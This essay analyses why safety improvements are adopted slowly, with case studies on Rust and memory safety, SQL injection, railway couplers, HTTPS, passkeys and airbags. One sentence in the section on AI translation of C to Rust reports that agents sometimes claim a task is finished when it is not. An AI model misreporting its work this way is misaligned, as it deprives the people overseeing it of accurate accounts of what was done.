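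### A remedy from 1963

Bounds checks are much older than Rust. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980) describes a compiler that Hoare's team at the British firm Elliott Brothers delivered in 1963. Programs built with it checked every use of an array, or numbered list of values, against the array's limits. Years later the firm asked its customers whether they wanted the option to switch off the checks so that finished programs would run faster. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often programs used an array outside its limits. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that in 1980 other language designers and users still hadn't learned this lesson.

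The delay since then is a little less bad than it looks, because a remedy that is both complete and fast has existed for operating systems and browsers for two decades at most. Java and many other languages check bounds, but they don't give programmers the close control over memory and hardware that parts of an operating system need. Rust offers both, and a researcher at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, invented it in 2006 (Hurley, 2024).

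### What Google found in Android

Google's Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24 per cent in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common.

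The team had adopted Rust for security, and its effect on productivity surprised them. In the table, C++ equals 100 on the three productivity measures.

| | C and C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | about 1,000 | about 0.2 |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | 100 | about 25 |
| Time in code review | 100 | about 75 |
| Revisions needed per change | 100 | about 80 |

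In a rollback, engineers withdraw a change that caused an unexpected problem, which often disrupts several other teams. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size and counted only those by Android's own developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. He tracked the data from 2023 to 2025 to see whether Rust's lead would shrink as more people used it, but the rollback rate kept falling. Rust fits slightly more functionality into each line, so matching changes by size slightly favours C++.

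Shorter reviews and fewer rollbacks count toward P in the adoption inequality. Google keeps nearly all of that gain, so it would have a reason to use Rust even if it gave little weight to the security of Android phone owners, who receive much of the safety gain. In the first nine months of 2025, Android's developers added slightly more Rust than C++, after deletions. Google was willing to switch, and it still took about six years to get that far with new code alone.

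### How far to trust these figures

The thousandfold difference in flaws is based on a single case in Rust. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, and its engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability there, in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines. If flaws occur independently, finding one is consistent with a true average of up to about 5.6 in 5 million lines, or 1.1 per million, which is still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

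Age is a more serious problem, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. But even if Google had found only a tenth of the flaws in its Rust code, the true rate would be 2 per million lines, so age can't explain a difference this large.

Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code "unsafe" and do things in it that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. At the rate for C and C++, those lines alone would contain about 200 flaws. The one near miss was in unsafe code. Vander Stoep suggests that reviewers check these blocks more carefully, and points out that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

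The productivity figures may also favor Rust because changes of the same size can differ a lot in difficulty. A team is more likely to choose Rust for a new, self-contained component, whereas many C++ changes are repairs to old code that nobody fully understands. This may explain some of the fourfold difference in rollbacks. The first people to learn Rust may also have been better programmers, although the overlap between the Rust and C++ groups limits this effect. Randomly assigning a language to each new component would settle the question. The figures also come from one company, which had already committed to Rust and has more money for tools and training than most. Still, Rust would be a dominant improvement for new code even if it did not reduce rollbacks.

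Memory safety also leaves many flaws in place. Google projected 36 memory-safety flaws in Android for 2024. Together with the shares above, this implies that other kinds of vulnerability rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, while memory-safety flaws fell by 84 per cent. Android grew over those years, so the rise doesn't mean its code got worse, but Rust would not have prevented most of these other flaws. Wallach gives the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit processor design. Rust programs can also crash. In November 2025, a Rust program that stopped when an expected value was missing led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare.

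### What switching costs

Programmers have to learn the new language. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* says Rust is somewhat harder to learn than C. Google runs a Rust course and is adding a part on unsafe code. Rust's advantage in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing expertise. A company that tried Rust for a year and measured the results would therefore probably underestimate the eventual gain.

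New Rust code also has to work with the C++ around it. Rust's compiler can't check the C++ side, so programmers need either special tools or careful checks by hand. Google has built such tools and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve them. Other companies can use the results for free, which gives a small firm a good reason to wait.

Rewriting is by far the largest cost. Google has around a billion lines of C++, with around 10,000 developers, according to a presentation published by the compiler project LLVM (2025). Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The AI company Anthropic (2026) gives a much lower figure of $3 million to $4 million for a million lines, or $3 to $4 a line. Testing may explain part of the difference, since aircraft software needs far more of it than an office tool does. Even at the lower figure,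 rewriting Google's C++ would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. By comparison, if 10,000 developers each lost two months to learning Rust, at an assumed $25,000 a month, it would cost $500 million.

A rewrite also takes people away from other work. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a team typically expects a rewrite to take nine months, but it takes 18 or more because the old program keeps gaining features that the team must also copy. Jarred Sumner, who created the widely used JavaScript tool Bun, thought that rewriting it by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. "We never would've done that," Sumner wrote.

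### Why old code can often wait

Google's argument for leaving old code alone is that its flaws gradually disappear as people find and fix them. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, then

flaws per line at age t = flaws per line when new × e^(−t/λ)

In Android and Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome), λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws lasted longer. The lifetimes it found give a ratio of 3.4, which implies that λ is about 4.1 years. The table applies both values of λ to a million lines of C++ that start with 1,000 flaws.

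| Age of the code | Flaws left if λ = 2.5 years | Flaws left if λ = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 449 | 614 |
| 5 years | 135 | 295 |
| 10 years | 18 | 87 |

A team about to write a million lines of new code can avoid 1,000 flaws by using Rust, and it has to write the code anyway. Rewriting a million lines of ten-year-old C++ in Rust by hand avoids between 18 and 87 flaws. At $3.5 million for the rewrite, each flaw avoided costs between about $40,000 and $190,000.

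If a company postpones rewriting its existing code for five years, most of the flaws in that code will be gone by then. But every year it puts off using Rust for new code, it adds new flaws and more C++ that it will later have to work around.

Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move new code to memory-safe languages. By the end, it had far fewer memory-safety flaws, even though it had more unsafe code than at the start. Android has followed the same pattern, and most of its code was still unsafe in 2024.

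The formula is based only on flaws people have found. If they search new code harder than old code, the old code will look safer than it is, and an easier way to search it would find more flaws. The formula also gives an average, and some old code is much more dangerous than the rest. The riskiest parts are parsers, which read files and messages that may come from an attacker. Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in C and C++. For this reason, Google chose Rust for the part of Quick Share that receives files from strangers' phones.

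It makes sense to rewrite such code first, whatever its age. Chromium's engineers have replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions. Rewriting can also make code faster. Chromium used to run its QR-code generator in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that limits the damage from an attack. The Rust version doesn't need one and is 20 times faster.

### Adding bounds checks to existing C++

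Adding bounds checks to the C++ standard library makes old code safer with less work than rewriting it. C++ programs rely on the library for ready-made parts, such as lists and strings, so the checks protect every program that uses it. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company added them, first in Chrome in 2022 and then across the servers that run Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps.

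The checks slowed Google's services by 0.30 per cent on average. They uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over ten years old. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs each year. Crashes caused by bad memory access fell by 30 per cent. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers.

Google did not have to retrain anyone in a new language, but the change still took work. Engineers turned the checks on in tests more than a year before they announced the results, and fixed hundreds of bugs that appeared. They then ran the checks in trial systems before extending them to live services over several months. At Google's scale, a slowdown of 0.3 per cent also requires many extra computers, so the checks are a dominant improvement only if fewer crashes and easier debugging make up for it, which seems likely.

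Hardened C++, like Goodyear's belted bias tyre, gives a company part of the benefit of switching while letting it keep what it already has. The checks cover errors like the one in the password program if those errors involve the library's own lists and strings. They don't cover code that handles memory directly in older ways, or programs that use memory after giving it back. Out-of-bounds errors of all kinds account for 40 per cent of the memory-safety attacks that Google's researchers tracked over a decade.

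Switching costs can't fully explain why this took so long. These are much the same checks that Hoare's customers refused to give up, and they don't require anyone to rewrite a program. Google found the slowdown "surprisingly low", which suggests engineers had been overestimating it. Their estimates may once have been right, since the slowdown is low partly because modern compilers remove checks a program doesn't need. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) also describes the performance work the change required.

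The checks are now part of C++26, the latest version of the C++ standard. They turn certain errors with unpredictable effects into violations that a program can detect as it runs (Dargo, 2026, *C++26*). According to Sutter, a longtime member of the C++ standards committee, they cover dozens of the most common operations, and both Apple and Google use them. C++26 also removes the danger of reading a variable before the program has given it a value, and a company only has to recompile its code to get this protection.

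### Safe database queries

Memory safety does nothing against SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a request to a database. SQL is the language that most databases use. Suppose a hospital's website looks up a patient by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the query returns every patient whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which means all patients. A Rust program can have this vulnerability as easily as a C program.

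A parameterised query sends the command and the name separately:

```
run("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = ?", name)
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the name. The database treats whatever is supplied there as a value and never as part of the command, so it only searches for the attacker's input as a patient's name. The safe version takes no more code than the unsafe one, and the database can often reuse its work when the same query runs again. The safe version also handles names like O'Brien, whose apostrophe would break the unsafe one. For new code, this is a dominant improvement with almost no switching cost.

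In old code, programmers have to find and change every query built by joining text. The work grows with the number of queries, but much of the benefit comes only when the last one is fixed, because an attacker who finds a single missed query may be able to compromise the whole database.

Programmers also go on making the mistake in new code, which switching costs can't explain. Both versions work in a demonstration, and the difference shows only when somebody attacks, so a beginner who copies the unsafe version from an old example gets no warning. The safe version also has a gap. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a column, so a programmer who wants to let users choose how to sort a table may go back to joining text. (The safe way is to check the user's choice against a list of permitted columns.)

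The best remedy is probably to make the unsafe version hard to write. Google reports success in eliminating cross-site scripting, a similar attack that plants commands in web pages, by putting safety rules into the tools its developers use. A database library could likewise refuse any query that a program builds from a user's input. Rust's compiler also rejects errors without relying on the programmer to remember the rules.

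### Government advice, Linux and Microsoft

Governments have mostly offered advice. In 2024, American officials argued that software companies could prevent many vulnerabilities by moving to memory-safe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hurley cites a June 2024 report in which agencies from several countries found memory-unsafe code in 52 per cent of 172 critical open-source projects. Such advice may correct a manager who underrates the benefit, but it doesn't make a rewrite cheaper, and software companies still bear little legal liability for the harm caused by flaws in their products.

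Developers can add safe code to Linux, the operating system at the core of Android, without rewriting its kernel. The kernel, which controls the hardware, is mostly written in C, an unsafe language. Android's version of the 6.12 kernel was its first with Rust support turned on, and it came with Android's first production driver (a program that runs a piece of hardware) written in Rust. Google is now working with the chip designer Arm and the software firm Collabora on a Rust driver for graphics chips.

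ITPro's *'1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code'* describes a job advertisement in which Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, set the goal of eliminating all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. After criticism on social media, Microsoft denied that it planned to rewrite Windows with AI.

### Translating old code with AI

AI could strengthen the case for rewriting by making it much cheaper. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to automatically translate C into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. Six teams began work in June 2025. Older tools translated C automatically too, but they copied its structure so closely that the result was mostly unsafe Rust, which has few of Rust's benefits.

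*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translated six interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The system first strips an interpreter down until it can do little more than print a word. AI agents translate that version, then restore the features one at a time, testing the whole program at each stage. Other agents check the work, because an agent sometimes reports that it has finished when it hasn't. The translations passed every test the system had been given, but only 62 to 92 per cent of new tests. Most also ran more slowly than the originals. To check security, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into one interpreter before translating it, and the Rust version had none of the memory-safety flaws among them.

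The largest of these projects is Bun, which Sumner moved to Rust in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. Bun was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and separate agents reviewed their changes. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, and Anthropic reports that it is smaller and 2 to 5 per cent faster. In one test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, as Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, so it has an interest in this result.

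Smaller projects have kept people more closely involved. Willison (2026) quotes the developer of the Ladybird web browser, who used hundreds of short prompts to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and required both versions to produce identical output.

| | Original language | Size | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six interpreters (Wang and colleagues) | C | 6,000 to 23,000 lines each | 28 to 90 hours each | $460 to $1,780 each | 62 to 92 per cent of unseen tests passed; most 28 to 51 per cent slower |
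| Part of Ladybird (Willison) | C++ | 25,000 lines of Rust | about 2 weeks | not given | identical output required |
| Bun (Anthropic; Gergely) | Zig | 535,000 lines | 11 days | about $165,000 | all existing tests passed; 19 faults found later |

Bun's translation cost about 31 cents a line, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's estimate for work by hand. But Bun had an engineer who knew the code thoroughly and a very good set of tests, which much old code lacks. Wallach points out that old programs often have poor tests and no description of what they should do except the code itself, so it is harder to show that a translation is equivalent than to produce it. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a project in which the company's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images. To check that the new version was equivalent, the team used differential fuzzing, feeding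 both versions the same large set of generated inputs and looking for differences. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new library was as fast as the old one, but the translation still needed human oversight.

Automatic translation from C to Rust is still partly a research problem. *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation* (Daws, 2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Linux-based system Ubuntu, is paying for a doctoral project on translating Ubuntu's security tools. Since AI is improving quickly, a company that waits a year may get a better translation for less money, which is another reason to put off the job.

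At 31 cents a line, translating the million lines of ten-year-old C++ would cost about $310,000, or between $3,600 and $17,000 for each memory-safety flaw avoided. That would often be worth paying to prevent a serious break-in. But translation also introduces new faults. Bun's translation introduced 19, or about 35 per million lines of the original, while the old C++ would have only 18 to 87 memory-safety flaws left to remove. Most new faults would be less dangerous than those flaws, and Bun's team has fixed all 19. Still, translating a stable old program with weak tests could easily break more than it repairs. Bun was a better candidate because its programmers were still constantly finding new memory errors.

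## Improvements that pay only when others adopt them too

A software company can translate its own code without asking anyone, but an American railway in the 1880s had less freedom to change its freight cars. A new coupler was of little use unless the next car had one too, and the cars spent much of their time in other railways' trains. For an improvement like this, P in the adoption inequality depends on how many others have already adopted it.

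### A game between two railways

Suppose railways A and B regularly exchange cars, and fitting a new coupler would cost each of them $3 million. If both fit it, each gets $7 million in benefits, a net gain of $4 million. If only one does, it gets no benefit and loses $3 million. The table gives each railway's net result in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B switches | B stays |
|---|---|---|
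| **A switches** | 4, 4 | −3, 0 |
| **A stays** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Once both have switched, neither wants to go back. But neither gains by switching alone, so the worse outcome, in which neither switches, can also last.

If A thinks B will switch with probability p, A can expect to gain from switching only if 4p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means p must be above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The threshold is much higher when more railways have to switch. If the coupler were useful only once ten other railways had switched, and they decided independently, A would have to be about 92 per cent sure of each one.

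Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in a bad one. They showed that this can't happen if the firms want the same thing and know everything about each other. Suppose A moves first. Once A has switched, B gets 4 by following and 0 by staying, so B follows. A can predict this, so it switches. With more firms, the same reasoning applies to each firm in turn, from the last to move back to the first.

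Two firms that both want an improvement may still not adopt it if each is unsure whether the other will. Suppose railway A is keen but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B is keen enough to follow. If A gains 4 when B follows and loses 3 when it doesn't, the expected value of switching is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, so A waits. If B has the same doubts about A, it waits too, and neither railway adopts the coupler. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

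Talking to each other solves the problem if both firms want to change, but it can make the problem worse if they disagree. A firm that prefers the old standard can threaten not to switch, even if it would switch once the other firm had.

### The case against lock-in

The theory shows that an industry can get stuck, but not that this happens often. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think it is rare, and they separate three claims that are often confused. The weakest is that early choices have lasting effects, which is true of any economy with durable equipment. A stronger claim is that a choice turned out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. The strongest is that people knew of a better, achievable alternative and still didn't take it. Only this last claim implies an avoidable market failure.

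The usual example of an avoidable mistake is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it because machines with the rival Dvorak layout were hard to find, so nobody trained on them. He repeated a claim that typists would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis examined this history in 1990 and found it highly problematic. Margolis and Liebowitz conclude in *Path Dependence* (1998) that claims of lock-in to inferior products have no empirical support in private markets.

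Their theoretical argument is that a large avoidable loss is also an opportunity, since somebody can profit by arranging the switch. If arranging it would cost more than it is worth, they say, there was no better alternative. This is a useful check on claims of lock-in, but it comes close to making lock-in impossible by definition. It also works less well for safety, because the workers who handle a dangerous coupler lose the most from it and could not afford to buy a million new ones.

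Spulber argues in *Unlocking Technology* that consumers coordinate well enough to eliminate lock-in. On this view, network effects (benefits that grow with the number of users) occur at most in information and communications technology and some electronics. The freight car seems to be a clear counterexample.

### Couplers and brakes

Until the 1890s most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. A worker stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Brakemen could recognise each other at a distance by their missing fingers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 coupling and uncoupling killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753, or about one in 20 of those employed.

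Braking was deadlier than coupling cars. To slow a freight train, men walked along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each. Aldrich reports in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that in 1889 falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions killed 3.25 of every 1,000 trainmen, while coupling killed 1.73.

Remedies for both had existed for years. In 1873, Eli Janney patented a coupler with two steel claws that locked when the cars met. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake used a pipe of compressed air, running the length of the train, to hold the brakes off. When the engineer let air out of the pipe, or the train broke in two, air from a reservoir on each car applied that car's brakes.

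Railways quickly adopted automatic couplers and air brakes on passenger cars. The Pennsylvania Railroad began using Janney's coupler on its passenger cars in 1876 but kept link-and-pin couplers on its 13,697 freight cars. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that by 1889 more than 90 per cent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with less than 8 per cent of freight cars.

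This comparison is the best evidence for a coordination problem, because the same companies were making both decisions. Passenger cars rarely left their own railway, while freight cars moved constantly between companies so that nobody had to unload them. An automatic coupler works only if both cars have one. A car without an air pipe cuts off the brakes on every car behind it. If crews join cars in random order, the benefits of partial adoption are very small:

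| Share of cars equipped | Joins that couple automatically | Cars the engineer's brakes reach in a long train |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 1 |
| 68 per cent | 46 per cent | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 81 per cent | 9 |

Crews could put the equipped cars at the front, but sorting a train takes time.

Fitting brakes to the freight fleet would also have been far more expensive, though, because the country had about a million freight cars and about 26,000 passenger cars. Air brakes also didn't work properly on long freight trains at first. Air drained only from the front of the pipe, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then ran into them. This gave railways a good technical reason to wait until 1887, when trials at Burlington led Westinghouse to fix the problem with a larger pipe and a valve that released air at each car.

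### Choosing a common coupler

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for firms to make their products work together: each firm can choose for itself, a committee can negotiate a standard, firms can follow a leader, or they can use converters. Leaving each railway to choose for itself had led to incompatible couplers. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887, and a manager who picked one had no reason to expect neighbouring railways to pick the same one.

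The committee was the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired cars. It put off the question for years, began studying it seriously in 1885, and recommended the Janney type in 1887. The next year the manufacturer, McConway and Torley, waived part of the patent so that rivals could make compatible couplers, which let railways buy the recommended type from more than one maker.

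Yet by 1890 only about a tenth of freight cars had automatic couplers. According to Invention & Technology, this was because "everybody was waiting for everyone else to act", as the game would predict. From a recommendation, A can learn which coupler B would choose, but not whether B will spend the money.

### The 1893 Act

The U.S. Congress' Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) became law on 2 March 1893, after a long campaign by Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed. From 1 January 1898, cars in interstate traffic had to couple automatically on impact, and crews had to be able to uncouple them without going between the ends. Every train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed.

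The Act didn't specify a coupler, but several of its rules dealt with coordination. It required the railways' association to set a standard height for the bars that held the couplers. It also let a railway that had fitted enough brakes refuse cars without compatible ones. In the game above, this right of refusal adds a cost to not switching. If a railway whose cars are turned away loses $5 million, A should switch once it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B will, compared with 43 per cent without this rule.

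The penalty was $100 for each violation. Coffin's opponents had estimated that the reform would cost $25 million to $30 million, or roughly $30 for each of the country's million freight cars, so one fine would cost more than equipping a car. But the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, used its power to grant extra time. Only 68 per cent of cars had the couplers by mid-1898. Many railways blamed the depression of the mid-1890s for their delay, and the final deadline became August 1900.

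An automatic coupler could still be dangerous if it didn't fit the one on the next vehicle. PastPaperHero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co., 196 U.S. 1 (1904)* describes how a worker named Johnson had to join an engine with a Janney coupler to a dining car with a Miller hook. Both were automatic, but they wouldn't couple with each other, so Johnson went between the vehicles and lost a hand. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Congress had already extended the rules in 1903 to all cars on interstate lines and required power brakes on at least half the cars in a train. The regulator raised that minimum to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

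### What happened to the injuries

The casualty figures below are McDonald's, and the rates follow from the number of trainmen employed each year.

| Year | Killed in coupling | Injured in coupling | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 1.0 | 20 |
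| 1902 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

The new couplers can't explain the whole drop, because injuries fell by more than a third in the first year, when railways had barely begun to comply. The depression had probably reduced both traffic and the number of inexperienced recruits. Even measured from 1894, though, the injury rate fell by about two-thirds by 1902.

British goods wagons kept their hand couplings, so Britain is a rough comparison group. According to Aldrich's figures, coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen fell by 55 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in Britain between 1889 and 1901. Most of the American improvement therefore seems to be real and due to the equipment.

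It did less for trainmen's overall safety. Deaths from coupling and braking together fell from 4.98 to 2.81 per 1,000 over those 12 years, but deaths from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54. Busier lines may account for some of that rise. The total death rate is therefore a poor measure of the couplers' effect, though railway work was still dangerous.

### Was coordination really the obstacle?

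Most railways opposed the law that made them all switch. They should have welcomed it if they had been in the game above, where every company is better off once all have switched. McDonald says they objected to the cost and feared the law would make them less efficient, although some parts of the industry preferred a single federal rule to differing state rules.

Railways could also coordinate when they wanted to. In 1886 those in the American South moved their rails within a couple of days to match the gauge used in the rest of the country, which is surely harder than replacing couplers one car at a time. Their cartel gave them a place to agree on the change, and it held prices up, so they could keep the savings.

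The likeliest reason for the difference is that couplers and brakes brought the railways less money. Aldrich says that the equipment raised productivity and that railways began to install it after 1888, before the law. But Usselman discusses an argument by the economist Albert Fishlow that air brakes added far less to productivity than steel rails did, and that railways were therefore rational to delay. Faster trains burned more coal, and freight cars spent only about a sixth of their time in moving trains anyway, so speed saved less than one might think. Steel rails covered 80 per cent of American track by 1890 without any law. (A railway could also lay them without asking its neighbours, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter.)

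Usselman answers that Fishlow may be right in hindsight, but that managers at the time didn't know how the economics would turn out. In their letters, they argued about whether speed was worth having at all. Uncertainty of this kind keeps firms waiting in Farrell and Saloner's model.

Preventing deaths saved the railways little money. Aldrich puts the cost to a railway of a worker's death in this period at perhaps $200. At that rate, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost the whole industry about $62,000, a tiny fraction of the $25 million bill. I think the coupler was a coordination problem on top of a split incentive. The 1887 standard solved much of the coordination problem but left the split incentive in place, so the railways still needed a law.

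### Encrypted web connections

Without encryption, anyone who controls part of the route between a reader and a website, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read or change the pages. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, prevents this. Most of the pages people loaded in 2015 were unencrypted, but by 2020 the great majority were encrypted, even though no general law had required it.

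A website that switched to encryption alone was better off than a lone railway, since it protected its own visitors straight away. But browsers refuse to run an unencrypted script inside an encrypted page, so a newspaper that relied on advertising networks could lose income if it switched before they did. Sites also had to buy, install and remember to renew a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to the site.

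Three things changed within a few years. First, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates at the end of 2015. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves it controls the address by placing a particular file there, and renews the certificate automatically. This cut K to almost nothing for many small sites.

Browser makers also put pressure on websites that didn't use encryption, somewhat as railways could by refusing cars without brakes. In 2017, Google's Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

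The third change attached speed to security. Under the older protocol a browser usually opens about six connections to a site and fetches one file at a time over each. HTTP/2, which became a standard in 2015, fetches many files at once over a single connection. The standard allows unencrypted use, but the main browsers offered it only over encryption. (They had a technical reason as well, because equipment that inspects unencrypted traffic often mishandles a protocol it doesn't recognise.)

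If a page has 60 small files and each round trip to the server takes 50 milliseconds, the old method needs ten rounds of requests, or 500 milliseconds. Setting up encryption might add two round trips, but HTTP/2 can then request all the files at once, so the total is about 150 milliseconds. Real pages gain less because large files take time to download under any protocol. Still, HTTP/2 gave managers who cared only about speed a reason to encrypt.

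The changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each one contributed, but a handful of organisations could make each of them. A few browser makers decide what nearly everyone's browser does, which is Farrell and Simcoe's third path, following a leader. The Pennsylvania Railroad was large, but it had no similar control over other companies' freight cars.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. When a user registers with a website, their phone or laptop creates both keys, sends the public one to the site and keeps the private one secret. The site sends a random number at each sign-in. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The site then checks the signature with the public key.

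With passkeys, customers have nothing to remember or type. A thief who copies a site's database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything. The browser also ties each passkey to the site's address, so a fake bank at a different address gets no usable signature, even from a customer it has fooled.

Google and Microsoft both report that people sign in faster with passkeys than with passwords, and fail less often. Both companies promote passkeys, and comparisons of this kind are likely to overstate the advantage. Failed password attempts can include guesses by attackers. People who have set up a passkey are probably more comfortable with technology than those who haven't, and a count of sign-ins leaves out anyone who gave up during setup. Passkeys plausibly are faster and more reliable, since unlocking a phone takes less effort than recalling a password, but the size of the advantage for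 an average customer is less certain.

Passkeys needed websites, browsers and device makers to support the same standard, and Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly committed to it in 2022. In 2026, all the main phones and browsers can use passkeys and many large sites accept them, though most of those sites also accept passwords.

A site that keeps passwords can add passkeys without waiting for its customers, so it avoids the loss that the lone railway faced. But it gives up much of the safety, because an attacker who can't defeat the passkey will try the password instead. The site can't remove the password while some customers have no other way to log in. Customers also have reasons to hesitate. They worry about losing their phones, they share accounts with their families, and moving passkeys between companies' systems can be awkward. If a site lets customers back in through an emailed link,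 an attacker who gets into their email can get into the account too.

Microsoft made new accounts passwordless by default in 2025 but left existing customers' passwords in place. Google similarly wrote its new Android code in Rust and kept most of the old C++.

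## Buyers who cannot judge safety: the case of automatic braking

People who sign in with a passkey can tell within seconds that it is easier than typing a password. Car buyers can't judge safety that way, because a test drive doesn't show how a car performs in a crash. Most of a carmaker's share of the safety gain comes from the higher price buyers will pay for a safer car. If buyers can't tell which cars are safer, b in the adoption inequality is close to zero, even if they would gladly pay for safety they could see.

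### How hidden quality can empty a market

George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Suppose owners know how good their cars are but buyers don't, and the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between nothing and $20,000. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $10,000. If the price drops to $6,000, owners of the better cars won't sell, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only $4,500 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody buys.

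Makers of new products choose how good to make them, and the result is similar. Suppose a good braking system costs a carmaker $300 and is worth $600 to a buyer, while a poor one costs $100 and is worth $150. If buyers can't tell them apart, both sell for the same price and the good one earns the carmaker $200 less. Every carmaker then installs the poor one, and buyers learn to expect it and won't pay more than $150.

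Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can prevent this. They work less well for safety, because a refund cannot undo an injury and a brand earns its reputation slowly when crashes are rare. In 2019 the United States had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving cars and light trucks, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator. With roughly 250 million such vehicles on the road, an average one would run into another about once in 115 years, so its owner will probably never find out how good its emergency braking is.

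### General Motors' airbags

Few drivers paid the extra two or three hundred dollars for airbags when General Motors offered them on large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs from 1974 to 1976. The company had prepared to build 100,000 such cars a year, but it sold about 10,000 in total.

Akerlof's argument only partly fits this case. Buyers could see the airbag on the list of options, so General Motors could charge for it. But buyers couldn't judge how well it worked, since hardly anyone had been in a crash with one. Critics also accused the company of barely advertising airbags and its dealers of steering customers away from them, which would have left buyers uninformed.

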